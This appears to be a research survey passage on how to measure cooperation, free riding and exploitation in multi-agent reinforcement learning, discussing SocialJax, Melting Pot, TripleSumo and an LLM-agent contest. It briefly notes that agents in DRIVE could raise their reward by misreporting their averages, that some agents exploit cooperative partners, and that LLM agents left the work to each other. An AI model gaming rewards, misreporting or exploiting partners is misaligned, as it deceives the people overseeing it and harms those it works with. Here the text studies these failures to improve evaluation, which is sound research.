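An agent trained with LIO can learn to pay for particular actions, but it can later stop distinguishing them from other actions. Yang and colleagues tested a paying agent with scripted partners during its training in Clean Up. At several points, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it also paid for misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and training no longer provided examples of both. Partners that kept exploring would continue to provide them.

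In DRIVE, an agent can increase its reward by understating its average. If two agents cooperate and each get a reward of 3, their honest replies are both 0. If one claims an average of 0, its reply is −3, which raises its own reward to 6 and cuts its partner's to 0. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can penalise cooperators unfairly, but they didn't test agents that lie.

LR2's reputation ratings separated cooperators from defectors well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the end of training, defectors had average reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even when a lone defector's payoff was 1.37. But Ren and colleagues report that as this payoff rises, agents find it harder to recognise cooperators, and cooperation can then die out.

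## How can one tell cooperation from free riding and exploitation?

Researchers face much the same problem as LR2's agents, which have to recognise cooperators from their behaviour. Researchers usually judge cooperation by the group's total return, but this can be the same whether the agents share the work or leave it all to one of them.

Suppose five agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. In one group, the agents take turns cleaning and earn 20 each. In another, four agents earn 25 each while the fifth does all the cleaning and earns nothing. Both groups have a total return of 100.

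### Measuring how a group divides its return

Three measures can distinguish these groups.

- **The lowest return** is what the worst-off agent earns.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. To get the Gini coefficient, add up the differences in return over all ordered pairs of agents, then divide by twice the number of agents times the total return. With an unpaid cleaner, eight ordered pairs differ by 25, so the coefficient is 200 / (2 × 5 × 100) = 0.2 and equality is 0.8.
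- **Nash welfare** is the product of the returns. Taking the fifth root, for five agents, turns it into a geometric mean on the same scale as the returns.

| Returns | Total | Lowest return | Equality | Nash welfare (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 each | 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Four earn 25, the cleaner earns 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Four earn 24.75, the cleaner earns 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.81 | 13.0 |
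| One earns 80, four earn 5 | 100 | 5 | 0.40 | 8.7 |

Equality falls only slightly when one agent works for no reward, especially in a large group. If nineteen agents receive the same reward and a twentieth receives nothing, equality is still 0.95. Nash welfare reacts too strongly to small changes, since increasing the cleaner's reward from 0 to 1 raises it from 0 to 13.

Negative returns cause further problems. Nash welfare has no sensible value for them, and *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) counts them as zero when calculating equality. In Escape Room, where two agents earn 10 and three lose 1, equality is then 0.4. If the three lost 100 each, equality would still be 0.4, but the lowest return would fall from −1 to −100.

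None of these measures shows who did the work. If five agents strip an orchard and earn 5 each, their rewards are perfectly equal. Du and colleagues list two kinds of measure that help. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents earn their rewards, so it is low if they eat everything early. Task-specific counts record behaviour directly, for example by tracking how much waste each agent cleared. Many of these counts apply to only one game, and Du and colleagues find little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness.

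To tell free riding from exploitation, we also need to know what the agents would have earned without cooperation. If the cleaner would have earned 5 in a group where nobody cleaned, it is worse off for having cooperated, and the others have exploited it. If everyone would have earned 0, the others are free riding, but the cleaner has lost nothing. A group of selfish agents can provide this baseline. In Commons Harvest, the poorest prosocial agent earned less than the poorest selfish one.

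### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram shows what an agent gains or loses by cooperating. It has two lines, one for the agent's payoff if it cooperates and one for its payoff if it defects, plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate.

The table does this for three games with three robots. At the gap, the payoffs are as before. The heavy door gives each robot 4 if all three push, and a robot that fetches a parcel instead of pushing gets 3. Any one robot can open the light door, which gives every robot 5, but each robot that pushes loses 2.

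| Other robots that push | Gap: push or wait | Heavy door: push or fetch | Light door: push or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 or 3 | 3 or 0 |
| 1 | 3 or 5 | 0 or 3 | 3 or 5 |
| 2 | 7 or 9 | 4 or 3 | 3 or 5 |

At the gap, the line for waiting is always higher, so there is both fear and greed. At the heavy door, the lines cross, and a robot does better by pushing once both others push. This is fear without greed, as in a Stag Hunt. The lines also cross at the light door, but in the other direction. A robot should push if nobody else will and otherwise wait, so it is stable for one robot to push while the other two free ride.

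In longer games, no single action counts as cooperation, so Guo and colleagues treated agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors. They then averaged the returns of mixed groups over 30 episodes.

SocialJax has nine environments. In Clean Up, Coop Mining and an arena version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the incentive to defect was mainly greed. In Coins, Mushrooms, Gift Refinement and three maps of Commons Harvest, it was fear, and a lone defector among cooperators did worse than if it had cooperated. Map layout also mattered. In the Harvest map with two closed rooms, it took more than one defector to do severe harm, because one that had stripped a room still had to find the entrance to the other.

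These results don't match the labels that Guo and colleagues give the games elsewhere. They list Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which should show greed, and Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, which shouldn't. The Coins result is especially puzzling because taking a coin of the wrong colour lowers only the partner's reward. If the partner sticks to its own colour, an agent that takes both colours should be able to earn at least as much as one that takes only its own. The diagram probably shows that these particular defectors played badly against cooperators, not that defecting can't increase an agent's reward.

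### Individual, exchanged and common rewards in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues also trained independent learners with different amounts of reward sharing. The columns in the table show how much a teammate's reward counts relative to an agent's own, from 0 for individual rewards to 1 for a common reward.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
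| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms that need two guards | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

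Some reward sharing raised the return in every environment, but more sharing wasn't always better. In Clean Up, agents with a common reward earned little more than half as much as agents that gave a teammate's reward a weight of one half. Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment and lazy agents. Results for partial sharing varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 340 at a weight of one half and 410 at three quarters, so the exact best amount of sharing is uncertain.

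Gift Refinement was the opposite case. A token triples each time an agent gives it away, up to twice, so one token can become nine. But the giver keeps none of them, so any weight on its own reward gives it a reason to keep its tokens. Guo and colleagues say that open Harvest also requires a common reward, but this depends on their rule of accepting the smallest amount of sharing that reaches 95% of the best return. A weight of 0.75 reached 94%, well within the variation between runs.

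They also counted cooperative behaviour in each environment. In Coins, agents with a common reward collected 164 coins of their own colour for a return of 164, so they took hardly any of each other's. Selfish agents collected 101 of their own but had a return of only 39. Each coin of the wrong colour lowers the total return by 1, so they must have taken about 62 of them.

The number of apples left on the map, used for Harvest, is a less reliable measure. Agents with the most altruistic social value orientation left 38 apples in the open map, compared with 24 for agents with a common reward, but earned only 255 instead of 420. They left apples for others that nobody ate, and an agent that never ate would score even higher on this measure.

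Rewarding an equal division can also fail. SocialJax uses an angle penalty like the one from Demir and colleagues. With a target of 45°, which represents equal rewards, agents in open Harvest earned 68, compared with 80 under a selfish target. They could meet the equal-reward target by stripping the orchard together. In Coins, the same target raised the return from 12 to 160, because rewards become unequal when only one agent steals.

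### Task return without the bonuses

Even when agents learn from extra rewards, their success should be measured by the task reward alone. *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (Wang, Das and Millard, 2023) reports both kinds of reward. In its simulation, TripleSumo, two four-legged robots called Ant and Bug try to push a third, Spider, out of a ring. Ant and Spider had already learned to fight each other when Bug joined. Bug received 500 for a win and −400 for a loss. At every step it also received a bonus if it or Ant moved towards Spider or if Spider retreated, minus a constant to discourage standing still.

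At the end of training, Bug's total reward was still negative because of the constant deduction, even though its team was winning more matches than it lost. Total reward alone would have made the team look like a failure. In GOV-REK, bonuses counted towards the return, so the return could make an unsuccessful team look successful.

Wang and colleagues measure success as the share of wins minus the share of losses, though they call it a probability of winning. This measure stayed between 0.15 and 0.47 in a test of 20,000 matches. A value of 0.3 could mean 65% wins and 35% losses, or 30% wins and no losses.

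The rise in this measure during training also doesn't prove that Bug learned to help Ant. A team loses if either member leaves the ring, so an untrained Bug can lose matches that Ant would have won. Bug could improve the team's record just by learning to stay inside. Replacing Bug with a robot that stays in the ring and does nothing would show how much Bug contributes.

### Good partners can be bad neighbours

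Even if Bug does help Ant, the two work together to push Spider out. Bug and Ant win and lose together, so a measure of fairness within their team would give them a perfect score even though Spider loses whenever they win.

The same can happen without a designated opponent. In the Harvest map whose rooms need two guards, a pair of agents can protect a patch of apples from overharvesting by keeping other agents away from it. The pair has to cooperate closely, but the excluded agents may get few or no apples. To judge how cooperative agents are, a researcher therefore has to measure the returns of every agent they affect.

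### Replacing the partners

Agents that train together can adapt so closely to one another that they do badly with anyone else. Melting Pot, the test suite from Leibo and colleagues, measures this by placing trained agents in a familiar game with unfamiliar partners, and no agent learns during the test. The partners are bots trained separately for a particular behaviour. In Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans only if others are cleaning.

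In resident mode, the tested agents are in the majority and meet a few newcomers. In visitor mode, they are in the minority and have to fit in with the bots. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

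Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, once on individual rewards and once on a shared reward. They call the agents trained on the shared reward prosocial. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests than the selfish ones. Bach or Stravinsky is a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In that game and in the Stag Hunt, with two of the algorithms, prosocial agents did about as well as selfish agents during training, but with unfamiliar partners their scores fell closer to those of agents that act at random. According to Leibo and colleagues, the prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

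Clean Up was an exception, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better there than random agents. Even selfish agents trained directly against the test bots did poorly, because someone has to clean. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

The main Melting Pot score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the bots' returns. It therefore measures how well agents do with strangers rather than how well they cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent scores 5 by exploiting a cooperative bot and 3 by cooperating with it, and the bot's loss doesn't count.

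Leibo and colleagues therefore also measured the bots' returns and how equally these were distributed. On average, bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, so the agents with lower scores were often the better partners. The exceptions were the cooking games and Chemistry, where agents carry molecules to keep reactions going. Prosocial agents had not learned these tasks well, probably because of the lazy agent problem. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' returns but made the returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some bots found a prosocial agent to exploit and others didn't.

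Another test fills every place in the game with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. In Clean Up, copies of an agent that only eats would soon run out of apples, and copies of an agent that only cleans would grow apples that nobody picked. In one version of Chemistry, agents trained with the algorithm OPRE did well together but badly in this test, because some had learned roles that depended on others doing the rest. A low score can therefore come from a useful division of labour as well as from free riding.

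### What contest scores measured

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues describe a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot in *Melting Pot Contest*. The contest was meant to test how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later examined whether the best entries were also the most cooperative. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels. For each entry, they estimated an ability θ for each label and a "base chance" ρ. They then predicted the entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven factors, using θ for each ability the scenario required and ρ for each one it didn't.

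High-scoring entries had a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity or at following conventions. The contest winner used a hand-written policy tailored to the individual games. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help.

The winner's policy supports this suspicion, but the base chance ρ is weaker evidence than it seems. Most scenarios required few of the abilities, so most of the seven factors in a typical prediction are ρ. If ρ is 0.95 and a scenario requires one ability with θ = 0.5, the predicted score is 0.5 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.37. Lowering ρ to 0.8 reduces it to 0.13. An entry with high scores will therefore tend to get a high ρ even if it cooperates well. Some labels also applied to only a few scenarios, so the estimates of those abilities are uncertain, as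 Tešić and colleagues acknowledge.

### Language-model agents

The same kind of test exists for agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a 2024 contest that measured whether such agents could find opportunities for mutual gain when interacting in natural language with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. The contest evaluated finished agents, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning in a social dilemma makes language models more cooperative or more exploitative.

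Answering that question would take at least two tests, one with copies of the trained agent and one with a greedy opponent. The table shows each agent's total payoff in both tests, using the earlier example of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperates until its partner defects | 30 | 9 |

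The test with copies can't show whether an agent defends itself or can be exploited by anyone, and the test with a defector hardly distinguishes an agent that defends itself from one that never cooperates. A third test, with a partner that always cooperates, is needed to see whether the agent would exploit such a partner, as the shaped Q-learner did.

### Removing the extra reward

If agents keep learning after a designer removes the extra reward, their behaviour shows whether they needed the reward only to find cooperation or also to maintain it. The expected result depends on the game.

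In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 0, 3 and 4, if a social preference has led both robots to push 95% of the time and is then removed, pushing is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 and fetching is worth 3, so cooperation should last. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, once the preference is removed, an agent whose partner cooperates gains 2 by defecting, so cooperation should break down. In a team with one shared reward, agents that have found the best joint policy have no incentive to leave it.

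Tang and colleagues ran a version of this test by training agents on randomised rewards and then continuing on the original reward. Their agents kept hunting together, and in Escalation they stayed on the path after the penalty returned. But cooperation was already an equilibrium in these games. Where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward, the experiments with social preferences and payments mostly measured agents while those preferences or payments were still in place. Lupu and Precup did switch off the gifts in Harvest, but they also switched off the beam that removes other agents, so the loss of gifts may not have caused the overharvesting that followed.

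The test also has to run long enough. With two actions and a standard policy-gradient method, the expected update towards defection is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of defecting. At p = 0.001, it is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. Agents that have almost stopped defecting may therefore keep cooperating long after defection would earn them more reward. Restoring some random exploration would show sooner whether their cooperation is stable.

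### Tests missing from work on sparse rewards

The experiments on exploration and on dividing a team reward mostly report success rates, win rates or returns for agents that trained together. These numbers show whether a team solved its task, but not whether every member helped. Fairness measures don't show this either when all agents share one reward, because an idle agent gets the same return as the busiest one.

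A simple check is to replace each agent in turn with one that does nothing and compare the team's results, as a difference reward does. When a team has more members than it needs, both the check and the reward can make every agent look idle. Recording what each agent did would resolve such cases. The study of language models that left the work to each other ran a similar check by blocking the influence of one agent's message, and the search for Overcooked rewards recorded how the cooks' actions were related.

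Tests with new partners are also rare. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains agents on four Melting Pot games but leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners. It replaces the individual rewards with their sum, which removes conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for a study of how communication helps a team, but we can't tell from the results how the agents would treat a stranger or a free rider.

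One obstacle has been the large amount of computing power that Melting Pot needs. In the Coins environment, SocialJax completes a billion training steps within three hours, while Melting Pot with a common training library takes about 150 hours on the same hardware. SocialJax is fast enough that researchers can train a set of selfish partners, or continue training after removing a bonus.
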